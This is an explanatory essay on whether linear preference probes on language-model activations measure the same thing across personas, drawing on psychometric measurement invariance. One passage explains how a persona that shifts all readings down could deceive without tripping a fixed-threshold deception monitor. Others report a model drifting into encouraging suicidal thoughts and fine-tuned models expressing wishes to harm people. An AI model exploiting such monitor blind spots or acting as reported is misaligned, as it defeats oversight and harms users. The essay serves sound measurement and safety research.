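# Testing whether an internal probe measures the same construct across personas and contexts

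## Probes, preferences and personas

A probe is a simple model that researchers fit to a language model's internal activations to estimate some quantity, such as whether the language model takes a statement to be true or how much it favours a task. Researchers usually fit the probe in one condition, most often ordinary conversation with a chatbot's default helpful Assistant character, and then use it in others, where the language model is playing a different character or has had further training.

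Suppose a preference probe fitted on the Assistant persona returns 1.2 for the request "Write a scene for a romantic comedy". When a prompt tells the model that it is a mathematician with no patience for creative writing, the same probe returns 0.3 for the same request. The mathematician may like the task less. But the prompt also changes the activations for every task, and part of that change could lower the reading for reasons unrelated to preference. We can't tell from the two readings alone whether one or both explanations are true. The readings are invented, but the request and persona come from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* by Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), who built a probe of this kind and applied it across personas.

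Psychologists face the same problem when they compare groups of people. If men cry less than equally depressed women, a questionnaire item about crying makes men look less depressed than they are. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same degree of the attribute get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. Psychometrics, the science of mental tests, has standard ways to check for this.

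### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every layer reads from this list by a linear projection and adds its result back in. At any depth, the list is therefore the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. In Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, it holds 5,376 numbers per token and passes through 62 layers. A single one of these numbers need not mean anything, because rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. A probe therefore looks for a direction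 in the space, which is a weighted combination of all the numbers.

*Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the general method, which is to train a second model to predict a property from the activations at some layer of the first. If the second model predicts well, the first has learned information relevant to the property. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method's popularity to studies of linguistic structure, which tested, for instance, whether sentence length could be recovered from a layer. They urge care in interpreting a successful probe, since a network can carry information that it never uses.

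A linear probe computes w·x + b, where x is the list of activations, w a list of weights of the same length and b a constant. Ridge regression chooses w and b to make the following sum as small as possible over the training tasks, where μ is the score that the probe should predict for each task:

Σ (μ − w·x − b)² + α‖w‖²

The first term is ordinary squared error, and the second penalises large weights. Without the penalty, least squares could generally reproduce every training score exactly, including the noise, because the probe has 5,376 weights and only 4,000 tasks to learn from. It would then do badly on new tasks. The constant b makes the readings match the training scores on average. Both w and b stay fixed after fitting, so when someone applies the probe under a new persona, only x changes, and anything that moves x along w changes the reading.

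### From choices to utilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone prefers one thing to another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Most economists have not gone that far. The distinction matters for probes because, if preferences were just choices, there would be no underlying mental state for a probe to measure.

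In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) distinguish revealed preferences, inferred from what an agent chooses, from stated preferences, learned by asking. They mainly measured stated preferences. They showed language models two descriptions of the world and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Gilg and colleagues instead measured revealed preferences by giving a model two tasks and having it pick one and then do it.

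Choices of this sort are inconsistent. The same model may pick differently when the order of the options changes, or simply when asked again. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, made that inconsistency the basis of measurement in 1927, using examples such as lifted weights and specimens of handwriting. On his account the value of an item fluctuates from one occasion to the next around a typical level, following a normal distribution, and whichever item has the higher value at that moment wins the comparison. Mazeika and colleagues use the version in which the two items fluctuate independently. If task A has mean value μ_A and standard deviation σ_A, and likewise for B, then

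P(A chosen over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Say a geometry problem has mean 1 and the comedy scene mean 0, each with standard deviation 1. The gap of 1 divided by √2 is 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is 0.76, so the model should pick geometry about 76 times in 100. With a gap of 2 it would be 92 times. Fitting runs the other way: an algorithm searches for the means and standard deviations that make the observed choices most probable. The fitted mean is the task's utility.

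Utilities can be estimated without comparing every pair of tasks. Ten thousand tasks make about 50 million pairs, but *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project as Gilg and colleagues' paper, used roughly 15 comparisons per task by concentrating on pairs whose estimated utilities were close. Three reruns with new random seeds gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the first set.

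Whether such numbers describe a model has to be tested, because choices that run in circles (A over B, B over C, C over A) would fit no utilities well. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes and found that such cycles were less likely in larger models, with a chance below 1% in the largest. Even utilities that fit well only summarise choices between pairs of outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities in the same way, and they predicted more than 85% of unseen choices in each of 28 fits. The study then made an outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low, depend on success in a writing competition, and reports a gap between utilities and behaviour.

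Adding 5 to every mean leaves these utilities' choice probabilities unchanged, as does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by 3. Thurstone therefore took one specimen as his zero and its spread as his unit, and he called the origin arbitrary. For the same reason, Gilg and colleagues, who fit a separate set of utilities for each persona, rescale each set before comparing topics across personas. In their data, the mathematician's choices put the romantic comedy near the bottom of its ranking, so we would expect the reading to fall somewhat. We can't determine the size of the fall from the choices, because the mathematician would make the same choices even if it disliked every task slightly more than the Assistant does, by the same amount.

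### How the probe is built, and how accurate it is

Gilg and colleagues posted their paper in May 2026 and have since revised it. They used two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and 6,000 tasks from five public collections: real user queries to ChatGPT, short instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that set a model's values against each other. They fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to choose the ridge penalty α, and kept 1,000 for testing. The test utilities came from a separate run of choices. The penalty mattered little. On Gemma, values of α from 1,000 to about 21,500 all gave correlations between 0.86 and 0.87 on the tasks used to choose it.

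The activations come from prompts that contain a single task, although the utilities come from choices between two tasks. For Gemma, they are read at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message. For Qwen, the best position was slightly later, at the last token before the reply begins.

On unseen tasks, the probe's readings correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, accounting for some 75% and 89% of the variance. But a probe could achieve such high correlations just by detecting the topic. If the Assistant likes mathematics and dislikes harmful requests, for example, a task's topic will predict its utility rather well. Gilg and colleagues call a feature that tracks the topic descriptive, and contrast it with an evaluative feature, which represents how favourable the task is to the model in its current context. To test for topic detection, they sorted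 the tasks into 14 topics, fitted the probe on 13 and tested it on the one left out. The correlations fell only to about 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. They also trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a model that turns a passage into numbers representing its content. This probe did worse than the probes trained on either model's own activations, and the difference grew on unseen topics. In the earlier report, which used a weaker encoder, the difference on unseen topics was larger, with correlations of 0.82 for Gemma's activations and 0.35 for the encoder's output.

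So the probe picks up more than topic, at least within the Assistant persona, but it is less clear that it picks up a single construct. When Gilg and colleagues removed the probe's direction from Gemma's activations and fitted a new probe on what remained, the new probe predicted held-out tasks on familiar topics almost as well, but its performance collapsed on unseen topics. Several directions can therefore predict about equally well on familiar topics but differ sharply on new ones. The original direction also depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. Refitting without the short instructions gave a direction whose cosine similarity with the original was 0.71 (1 would mean identical), although the utilities of the remaining tasks hardly changed. Generalizing to new topics is real evidence in a direction's favor, but it doesn't guarantee that the direction will generalize to new personas.

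### Personas set by prompt and by training

A persona is the character a model speaks as, and the simplest way to set one is to describe it. Gilg and colleagues wrote paragraph-long descriptions of characters, including a slacker who hates effort and an evil character who enjoys cruelty, and placed each description before the task in the user's message. The Assistant gets no description. To check whether leaving out the prompt affected the results, they repeated the measurement with "You are a helpful assistant" in front of 200 tasks. The resulting utilities correlated at 0.975 with those from the bare prompt. Preferences differed across personas, with no two sets of utilities correlating above 0.51 among the Assistant and the six other personas they kept. The evil character's utilities had a mild negative correlation with the Assistant's.

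The other way to give a model a persona is fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the character, which changes the model's weights. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to act as a sadist, and they also used versions of Llama-3.1-8B that another group had trained to be, for example, sarcastic or poetic. A persona prompt only gives the same network more text to process, whereas fine-tuning changes the network that produces the activations the probe reads. Even an identical input can therefore yield a different x after fine-tuning.

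Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network learns many characters in its first stage of training, when it must predict text by and about all sorts of people, real and fictional. Later training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code, with no other hint of malice, begin to express a wish to harm people, because the training examples would be evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. The same training no longer has that effect if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, which fits the account because writing it then shows only obedience. Marks and colleagues also cite evidence that a network represents the Assistant with the same internal features it uses for other characters. They leave open how complete the account is, and in particular whether anything besides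 the persona has goals of its own.

If characters do share features, a probe fitted on the Assistant might work on others too. But shared features don't guarantee a shared scale. Two characters could represent liking along the same direction while one has a higher value along it for every task because of style or tone.

### Who compares readings across conditions

Persona researchers compare probe readings across personas to find out how characters differ inside the network and when a model slips from one to another. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three models to play 275 roles and extracted a direction that separates the default Assistant from the rest. They tracked the reading along that direction through whole conversations. In one, with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant turn by turn and ended up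 encouraging suicidal thoughts. Even with the persona prompt and weights unchanged, measuring this drift requires the reading to mean the same thing at turn twenty as at turn one.

Safety monitoring depends on the same assumption, and the stakes are higher. A developer has to train a deception probe on some set of personas, and Gilg and colleagues point out that real deception in deployment might come from a persona far outside that set. A monitor commonly raises an alarm when the probe's reading passes a fixed threshold. A persona that lowers every reading could deceive without triggering the alarm, even if the probe still scored that persona's lies higher than its honest answers.

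The third group studies AI welfare, the question of whether things can go well or badly for an AI system in a way that matters morally. The project's earlier report gives this as its main motive, because on several theories a being with interests must have internal states that represent things as good or bad for it. Gilg and colleagues do not take their results to show that models have experiences. They do suggest that personas are more likely candidates for welfare than the models that produce them, because a welfare subject seems to need broadly consistent preferences. Anyone who pursues that suggestion will want to know whether one persona finds its work worse than another does. Pairwise choices don't measure this difference in level, so researchers will be strongly tempted to infer it from the probe's raw readings.

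## What it means for a probe to measure the same thing in two conditions

A researcher who compares raw readings across personas assumes that two personas who value a task equally will get the same reading for it. We can call the value that a persona places on a task its latent preference. Nobody observes it directly, so researchers have to infer it from indicators, which are observed variables such as a probe's reading, a utility, or a rating that the model gives when asked. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, turns the assumption into a definition, which he credits to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. Write η for the latent preference, y for the indicator and g for the condition (in psychometrics, the group). The indicator has measurement invariance if

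F(y | η, g) = F(y | η)

for every value of η and every g, where F is the distribution of the indicator. In other words, once we know how much a persona likes a task, learning which persona it is should tell us nothing more about the reading. The crying item fails because, among equally depressed people, knowing someone's sex still helps to predict the answer. The definition covers the whole distribution, so readings that have the right average but scatter more widely under one persona also violate it.

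An invariant probe can give different scores in two conditions, and Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, warn against confusing invariance with equal scores. The evil character's utilities correlate negatively with the Assistant's, so an invariant probe should give very different readings for many tasks under those two personas. Equal readings can also mislead. If the mathematician likes geometry more than the Assistant does, but its prompt lowers every reading, the two effects could cancel out.

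Invariance also holds only with respect to particular conditions. Meredith points out that a measure can be invariant between men and women, but not once we divide each sex into age groups. Similarly, a probe might work the same way for the Assistant and a prompted mathematician, but not for a mathematician produced by fine-tuning, or for the same prompted character forty turns into a conversation. Meredith calls invariance an idealization that nobody can finally establish in practice. Researchers can still look for specific ways it fails, but they need a model of how the indicators depend on the latent preference to do so.

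### The factor model

The standard model is a straight line plus error, with a separate line for each condition:

y = ν_g + λ_g η + ε

The intercept ν is the value of the indicator when the latent preference is zero. The loading λ is how much the indicator changes when the latent preference increases by one unit, and ε is everything else that affects the indicator. Suppose that ν is 0.2 and λ is 0.5 for the Assistant. A task with a latent preference of 2 then gets an average reading of 1.2, which was the Assistant's reading for the romantic comedy. The mathematician's reading for the same task was 0.3. If ν and λ are the same for both personas, the mathematician's latent preference is 0.2, and it really likes the task much less. But we would also see 0.3 if its preference were still 2 and the intercept had fallen to −0.7, or if the loading had fallen to 0.05.

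With several indicators, y, ν and ε become lists with one entry per indicator, and the loadings form a list Λ. The model then predicts the averages μ and the covariances Σ of the indicators in each condition:

μ_g = ν_g + Λ_g α_g

Σ_g = Λ_g ψ_g Λ_g′ + Θ_g

Here α is the mean of the latent preference, ψ is its variance, and Θ contains the error variances. In *Simultaneous Factor Analysis in Several Populations*, Jöreskog (1970) gave a method for fitting such models to several groups at once. The researcher could let any loading or variance differ between groups, or force it to be equal and see how much worse the model fitted. His models did not include intercepts or means. Sörbom added means in 1974, and Meredith insists on modelling them because adding a constant to every score in one group doesn't change the covariances.

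The error term, ε, means something slightly different for a neural network than for a person. A person asked the same question on two days may give different answers partly by chance. A language model that processes the same prompt twice produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the probe's reading hardly varies. Meredith divides ε into chance error and a specific factor, which is stable but unique to one indicator. For a probe, ε is almost entirely the specific factor, which consists of whatever else about the task, such as its length or vocabulary, moves the activations along the probe's weights.

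### Four levels of invariance

Configural invariance requires only that the same indicators reflect the same latent variable in every condition. In Meredith's version, loadings that are zero in one group must be zero in all groups, and the other loadings must keep the same sign. Configural invariance alone doesn't justify comparing numbers across conditions. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a health questionnaire, attributes its failure either to groups differing in what there is to measure or to different items measuring it. A probe fails at this level if, under some persona, its readings stop tracking preference or fall as preference rises.

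Gilg and colleagues found a direction that nearly does this. They removed the probe's direction from Gemma's activations, fitted a second, removed that too, and fitted a third. They then scored tasks with each of the three under about twenty persona prompts. The second direction tracked the personas' utilities nearly as well as the original, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58. The third direction's correlation averaged about 0.50 on personas with positive values, but only 0.16 on prompts that explicitly inverted the model's usual preferences. Testing it only on the positive personas would have missed this drop.

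Metric invariance also requires equal loadings across groups. A one-unit increase in the latent variable then has the same meaning in every group, as *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* puts it for surveys of human values. This lets us compare gaps and slopes. For example, we could ask whether the mathematician separates geometry from comedy more sharply than the Assistant does, or whether the slacker's preference falls faster as tasks get longer. Without metric invariance, the same 2-unit gap in latent preference might appear as 1.0 in the Assistant's readings and 0.4 in a deadpan character's.

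A correlation can't reveal this kind of failure, because multiplying every reading by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged. Persona studies usually report a transfer correlation, which is the correlation between a probe's readings in a new condition and the utilities for that condition. This correlation could be equally high for the Assistant and the deadpan character. A high transfer correlation is therefore good evidence that the probe tracks preference in the new condition, but no evidence that the loading or the intercept has stayed the same.

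Loadings can also differ when the underlying relationship hasn't changed. Meredith describes a case in which the indicator rises with the latent variable along an S-shaped curve. The curve is steep in the middle of the range and flat near the top, so straight lines fitted to a group in the middle and a group near the top have different slopes. A persona that loves nearly every task could have a low loading for this reason alone.

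Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. A difference between two personas' average readings then reflects a difference in their average latent preference, so we need scalar invariance to say that one persona likes its work less than another. It fails if a persona prompt shifts every reading by a constant, which is called intercept bias.

Meredith gives an example in which 86 women and 71 men took twelve cognitive tests. The same loadings worked for both sexes, but a model that attributed every sex difference to the shared abilities fitted poorly. General information was one of the tests that differed, and Meredith is almost sure this was because the men had more education. When he pooled the sexes, he needed a fourth factor to get a satisfactory fit, and it was essentially uninterpretable without knowing that it represented sex. Someone who pooled readings from many personas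 could similarly mistake a difference in intercepts for an extra dimension of preference. A failed invariance test is also hard to interpret, because the men's extra knowledge was presumably real, and Meredith warns that the data may not distinguish a natural group difference in what only one test measures from a bias in that test.

Strict invariance also requires equal error variances, which matters when someone acts on single readings. Suppose an alarm goes off at readings of 2 or more, and a certain latent value gives an average reading of 1 under both of two personas. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 under one persona and 1 under the other, the alarm goes off about 2% of the time under the first and 16% under the second. Meredith raises this problem for hiring, where equally qualified applicants from different groups would have different chances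 of selection, and he considers strict invariance essential for practical users of tests. Wu, Li and Zumbo go further and call it necessary for comparing constructs at all. Strict invariance seems the right requirement for a monitor with a fixed threshold, but it seems too demanding for comparing average probe readings, since unequal scatter around the same line doesn't change the average.

### Tasks as units or tasks as items

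To compare personas with this model, the natural choice is to treat tasks as the people (the units), personas as the groups, and different measures of preference as the test questions (the indicators). Each row of data is then one task under one persona, with columns for the probe's reading, a stated rating, and any other measures. Gilg and colleagues have most of the data for this, since they measured utilities for the same 6,000 tasks under the Assistant and six other personas. The latent mean α is a persona's average preference over those tasks, so it depends on which tasks are included. For example, an evil persona will seem more contented if more of the tasks are harmful requests.

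In most psychological studies, the groups consist of different people. Here every persona is given the same tasks, so the groups are paired, as when psychologists test the same people several times. Wu, Li and Zumbo apply their recommendations to such repeated tests and to groups defined by an intervention, perhaps the closest match to a persona prompt.

Because the personas are tested on the same tasks, the probe's errors may correlate across personas. For example, an oddly worded task may raise the probe's reading under both the Assistant and the mathematician. *Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale* handles the same problem in a questionnaire that people filled in on four occasions by letting an item's errors correlate from one occasion to the next. The equivalent for probes is to fit one model to all the personas and let the probe's errors on the same task correlate across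 them. A researcher who treated 6,000 tasks under two personas as 12,000 independent cases would misjudge the precision of the estimated difference between the personas.

A study can also copy an ordinary questionnaire more literally, with personas as the respondents and tasks as the items. The latent variable is a trait on which personas differ, such as fondness for mathematics, and the groups are sets of personas, such as those created by prompts and those created by fine-tuning. This design needs many personas. Before choosing their final set, Gilg and colleagues measured 16 personas on 500 tasks, but 16 respondents are far too few to estimate how 500 items vary together. The 275 roles that Lu and colleagues used might be enough for a short list of tasks.

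This arrangement has a more serious weakness if all the readings come from one probe. Suppose a persona's gloomy tone lowers its reading by the same amount for every task. That persona then looks like a respondent who scores low on everything, and the analysis will count the shift as part of a general trait, something like enthusiasm. We need other kinds of measures of the same tasks to find out whether the shift reflects preference, so the rest of the discussion uses tasks as the units.

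### Why one probe is not enough

If a probe is the only indicator, no amount of data will show whether its intercept has changed. Its average reading under a persona is ν + λα, the intercept plus the loading times the mean preference, and we observe only the total. Suppose the average over all the tasks is 0.8 for the Assistant and 0.3 for the mathematician, and that we know the loading is 0.5 for both. The zero point of the latent preference is arbitrary, so we can set the Assistant's mean to zero, which makes its intercept 0.8. The mathematician's 0.3 could then come from a mean preference of −1 and the same intercept (0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3), from a mean preference of 0 and an intercept of 0.3, or from anything in between. More tasks would give a more precise estimate of the 0.3, but they wouldn't show how much of it comes from the intercept and how much from the preference. In practice we don't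 know the loading either. Each persona gives us one mean and one variance, and the model has five unknowns: ν, λ, α, ψ and the error variance.

Three indicators are enough to test whether the loadings and intercepts are the same for both personas. Across the two personas, they give six means, six variances and six within-persona covariances, or 18 numbers. A model with equal loadings and intercepts has 14 unknowns: three loadings, three intercepts, six error variances, and the mathematician's latent mean and variance (we set the Assistant's to 0 and 1). Fourteen unknowns can't in general reproduce 18 numbers, so the model can fail to fit the data. The covariances between the two personas provide further checks.

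Such a test detects disagreement among the indicators. If the mathematician's mean preference really is lower by 1, each indicator's average should fall by its own loading, say 0.5 for the probe and 1.5 for a stated rating. If the probe falls by 0.5 and the rating does not change, something other than preference has affected at least one of them. But if the persona prompt has a side effect that lowers every indicator in proportion to its loading, the data will be exactly what a real fall in preference would produce, and no test on those indicators can separate the two. Similarly, halving all the loadings has the same effect on the data as halving every latent preference. The test therefore depends on choosing indicators that a side effect is unlikely to move together.

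### Choosing the other indicators

The easiest indicators to add are more probes. Gilg and colleagues fitted probes to Gemma at 20 layers, from 3% to 95% of the way through the network, and at several token positions. Three positions around the end of the user's turn gave correlations within 0.01 of each other. From about layer 26 onward, probes at different layers have similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.8 between neighbouring ones. A probe trained at one of these layers also works well on activations from another. A researcher could also split the training tasks in half and fit a probe to each half.

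Probes at different late layers read nearly the same information. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so whatever the persona prompt causes the network to add at layer 20 is still there at layers 32 and 40 unless something later cancels it. If the prompt moves the activations along one probe's weights, it will tend to move them along the weights of any similar probe too. The probes then share their errors, and the shift looks like a real change in preference. Five late-layer probes could pass tests at every level of invariance while sharing the same large intercept bias. Splitting the training tasks only guards against noise in the fitted weights. A researcher can let the probes' errors correlate in the statistical model, but needs enough other indicators to identify the latent preference.

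Probes that point in other directions are a little better. Gilg and colleagues removed the original direction and found a second one, which is orthogonal to the first by construction. But the second direction does badly on unseen topics, and a persona prompt could easily move the activations along both. Early-layer probes are also close to orthogonal to late-layer ones. Even at layer 2, a probe's readings correlate with the utilities at about 0.6, but a probe that early probably picks up little beyond the words of the task.

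Utilities come from behaviour, so their errors may have different causes from the probe's, but some of the agreement between the two comes from training the probe to reproduce the utilities. Gilg and colleagues test the probe on separate tasks, with utilities from a separate run of choices, so it can't score well just by memorising noise. This doesn't remove systematic errors in the choice procedure. If a model tended to pick whichever task had the shorter description, regardless of what it liked, the utilities from both runs would reflect that habit and the probe would have learned to predict it. Utilities can help to show whether a probe tracks a persona's preferences, but not whether the persona shifts all the probe's readings up or down (a change in intercept), because the zero of each persona's utility scale is arbitrary.

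That leaves stated ratings, such as a model's willingness to do a task on a scale from 1 to 10. The scale is nominally the same for every persona, and nobody fitted the probe to it. But a model may not keep to the scale. When Gilg and colleagues pushed Gemma's activations along the probe's direction in one experiment, the model's self-reported willingness ranged from 0 to 12 out of 10. Ratings can also be biased, since a boastful character may claim to love everything. But a boastful character's ratings and its probe readings would probably go wrong for different reasons, so a disagreement between them would be informative in a way that a disagreement between two late-layer probes would not.

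### Binary choices

So far we have treated the indicators as continuous, as probe readings are, but choices and ratings are categorical. In *Does strict invariance matter?*, Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) model each categorical answer as a continuous response divided by thresholds, so that a person answers "yes" whenever the response is above a certain point. The level of invariance needed depends on the number of categories and on whether one compares latent means estimated by the model or averages of the raw answers.

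| Type of indicator | To compare latent means | To compare raw averages |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Scalar | Scalar |
| Ordered, three or more categories | Scalar | Strict |
| Yes/no | Strict | Strict |

Comparing two groups on a yes/no answer requires strict invariance because each group gives us only one percentage. Suppose the underlying response averages half a unit above the threshold. If its standard deviation is 1, the answer will be "yes" 69% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, it will be "yes" 60% of the time, even though the average is the same. Someone who sees only the percentages can't tell whether the second group likes the thing less or just answers more erratically. Adding a third answer category gives a second percentage for each group, and if the thresholds are the same in both groups, the two percentages determine the average and the spread.

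Comparing raw averages can produce spurious group differences with both yes/no items and items with seven categories. Tse and colleagues simulated two groups with the same latent mean but gave some items larger error variances in one group. A t-test on the raw averages should have found a spurious difference in about 5% of runs. With three noisier items, it found one in up to 18% of runs for yes/no items and almost 20% for seven-category items. Of the 31 published studies with categorical items that Tse and colleagues reviewed, only 42% had checked for this problem by testing for strict invariance.

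A language model's pick between two tasks is also a binary response, but it depends on the difference between two latent preferences. In the example of the geometry problem and the comedy scene, with means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the model picks geometry 76% of the time. A more erratic persona with the same means but standard deviations of 2 would pick geometry only 64% of the time. If we fitted its choices assuming standard deviations of 1, we would estimate a gap of 0.5 between the means and conclude that its preference was half as strong. Estimating the standard deviations separately for each persona doesn't solve the problem, because each persona's scale has an arbitrary unit as well as an arbitrary zero.

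One remedy would be to have the language model rate how strongly it prefers one task to the other, on a scale with several steps. If Tse and colleagues' argument also applies to pairwise comparisons, scalar invariance would then be enough to compare the size of the gap across personas, as long as the researcher estimated the gap with the measurement model instead of just averaging the answers.

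## How shifts in intercepts and slopes distort comparisons

The simplest way for a persona prompt to break scalar invariance is to move the activations of every task by the same amount. Call this displacement δ, and suppose it has nothing to do with how much the persona values anything. Perhaps the prompt just makes the text gloomier. The activations for a task change from x to x + δ. The probe's weights w and constant b stay as they were, so the new reading is

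w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ

The extra term w·δ doesn't depend on the task, so it shifts every reading by the same amount. This is called intercept bias, because the intercept changes from ν to ν + w·δ while the loading stays the same.

The size of the bias depends on the direction of δ as well as its length. If δ is orthogonal to w, then w·δ is zero, however far the activations have moved. Ridge regression gives some protection because its weights are always a linear combination of the training activations' deviations from their mean, so any part of δ orthogonal to all of those deviations has no effect on the readings. But persona prompts and tasks often differ in similar ways. Suppose the Assistant dislikes writing sad poems, and the probe has learned to give gloomy text a lower reading. A prompt describing a gloomy character could then lower the reading for a geometry problem too.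 The fitting doesn't discourage this, because all the training activations come from the Assistant without a persona prompt.

### A shift of −0.8

Suppose the Assistant values five tasks at 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. A second persona, the pessimist, values them the same, but its prompt gives w·δ = −0.8. For simplicity, assume the probe has a loading of 1, no error and, for the Assistant, an intercept of 0. A welfare researcher flags any task with a reading below −0.6 as strongly disliked by the persona.

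| Task | True value for both personas | Assistant's reading | Pessimist's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.8 (flagged) |
| D | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.3 (flagged) |
| E | −1 | −1 (flagged) | −1.8 (flagged) |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

The researcher would conclude that the pessimist likes its work less than the Assistant does, and that it strongly dislikes three of the five tasks instead of one. Both conclusions are wrong. However, the correlation between the readings and the true values is exactly 1 for both personas. The formula for the correlation shows why:

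r = Σ (y − ȳ)(η − η̄) / √( Σ (y − ȳ)² × Σ (η − η̄)² )

Here y is a reading, η is a true value, and ȳ and η̄ are their averages over the tasks. If we add −0.8 to every reading, ȳ also falls by 0.8, so y − ȳ doesn't change. The same is true for any other constant.

Gilg and colleagues report their cross-persona results as correlations, for all 42 ways of fitting a probe on one of seven personas and applying it to another. In some experiments they also report pairwise accuracy, which is how often the probe puts two tasks in the right order. Both statistics suit their question, which was whether personas share information about preferences. But a uniform shift changes neither of them, however large w·δ is, so they can't support a comparison of levels.

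A measure of absolute error would reveal the shift. In the example, the mean squared error is 0 for the Assistant and 0.64 for the pessimist. But we can calculate these errors only because we made up the true values. With a real model, the obvious substitute for the true values is each persona's utilities.

### Why utilities can't correct the shift

Suppose instead that the probe works perfectly and the pessimist really values every task 0.8 less than the Assistant does. Its true values and its readings are then both 0.2, −0.3, −0.8, −1.3 and −1.8. It still makes the same choices as the Assistant, so the fitted utilities are also the same as before, and we can't tell from the readings and utilities whether the probe is biased or the pessimist really likes the tasks less.

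It might seem that we could isolate the intercept by regressing each persona's readings on its own utilities. But each persona's utilities have an arbitrary zero and unit, so we have to write a utility as u = (η − m_g)/s_g, where m_g is the latent preference that happens to sit at zero on persona g's utility scale, and s_g is the size of the scale's unit. Substituting this into the factor model gives

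y = (ν_g + λ_g m_g) + λ_g s_g u + ε

The regression gives us the total ν_g + λ_g m_g, but not the two terms separately. For the pessimist, the total is −0.8, which could mean an intercept of −0.8 with the utility scale's zero in the same place as the Assistant's, or an intercept of 0 with a zero that is 0.8 lower. If we rescale the utilities to average zero for each persona, m_g becomes the persona's mean preference, and the total is just its average reading, which we already knew. The slope has the same problem because it multiplies the loading by the arbitrary unit s_g, so we can't use utilities to tell whether two personas have equal loadings either.

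The personas' utility scales have no common zero, and collecting more choices of the same kind will not create one. We have to set it with an extra assumption, for example by choosing an anchor item that we have reason to think both personas value equally.

### Subtracting each persona's average

A natural response is to centre the readings, which means subtracting each persona's average reading from all of its readings. In the first version of the story, where the probe is biased, this works perfectly. The pessimist's readings become 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, and the researcher flags one task for each persona. In the factor model, if the errors average out, a centred reading is

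y − ȳ = λ_g (η − α_g) + ε

Centring removes the intercept, but it also subtracts α_g, the persona's mean preference. In the second version of the story, where the pessimist really does dislike its work, centring gives exactly the same numbers and hides the dislike. If the pessimist valued every task 0.3 less and the prompt added a bias of −0.5, centring would remove both. Every persona's centred readings average zero by construction, so we can't use them to tell whether one persona likes its work less than another.

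Because the probe is linear, subtracting the average displacement between the two personas from every activation x before applying the probe gives the same result as subtracting the difference between the average readings afterward. Correcting the activations is therefore no improvement, though it may look more principled because it acts on the network's internal state.

Centring also requires the same tasks for every persona. If a persona in deployment receives mostly harmful requests and dislikes them, its average reading will be low because of that dislike, and centring will make the requests it dislikes least look like ones it enjoys. Centring is useful for questions about relative liking over a shared set of tasks, though answering them still requires equal loadings.

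Intercept bias also occurs in carefully built professional tests. In *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) analysed SAT scores and grades from students at 176 American colleges and universities. On average, Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower in mathematics than white students with the same standing on the underlying factor. Culpepper and colleagues rejected invariance for the mathematics test in 74.5% of the Black–white comparisons, each covering one year's entrants at one institution, but found no intercept differences for the writing test. Centring the mathematics scores within each group would have removed the intercept bias along with any real group difference in the factor. They could separate the two because they had several indicators, including school grades, and assumed that at least one worked the same way in every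 group.

### When the slope changes

A persona prompt can shift activations by a different δ for each task. The part of w·δ that is constant across tasks changes the intercept, the part that rises or falls with preference changes the loading, and the rest adds to the error.

A deadpan character might again value the five tasks at 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. This time, the prompt changes each reading by −0.6 times the task's value, so the loading falls from 1 to 0.4 and the readings are 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4. Their correlation with the true values is still 1, and their average is still 0. But the gap between the best and worst tasks shrinks from 2 to 0.8, and the researcher's flag at −0.6 no longer marks any task, although the deadpan character dislikes task E as much as the Assistant does. Someone comparing the two characters' readings would wrongly conclude that the deadpan character hardly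 cares which task it gets.

The averages agree here only because the true values average zero. If both personas valued every task 1 unit more, the Assistant's average reading would be 1 and the deadpan character's would be 0.4. An unequal loading can therefore look like a difference in the average preference as well as in the strength of preferences. Centring would remove the gap between the averages, but the deadpan character's readings would still be too close together. Dividing each persona's readings by their standard deviation would fix that, but would also make every persona's preferences look equally strong, so we could not recognise a character that really was indifferent.

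### From a reading back to a preference

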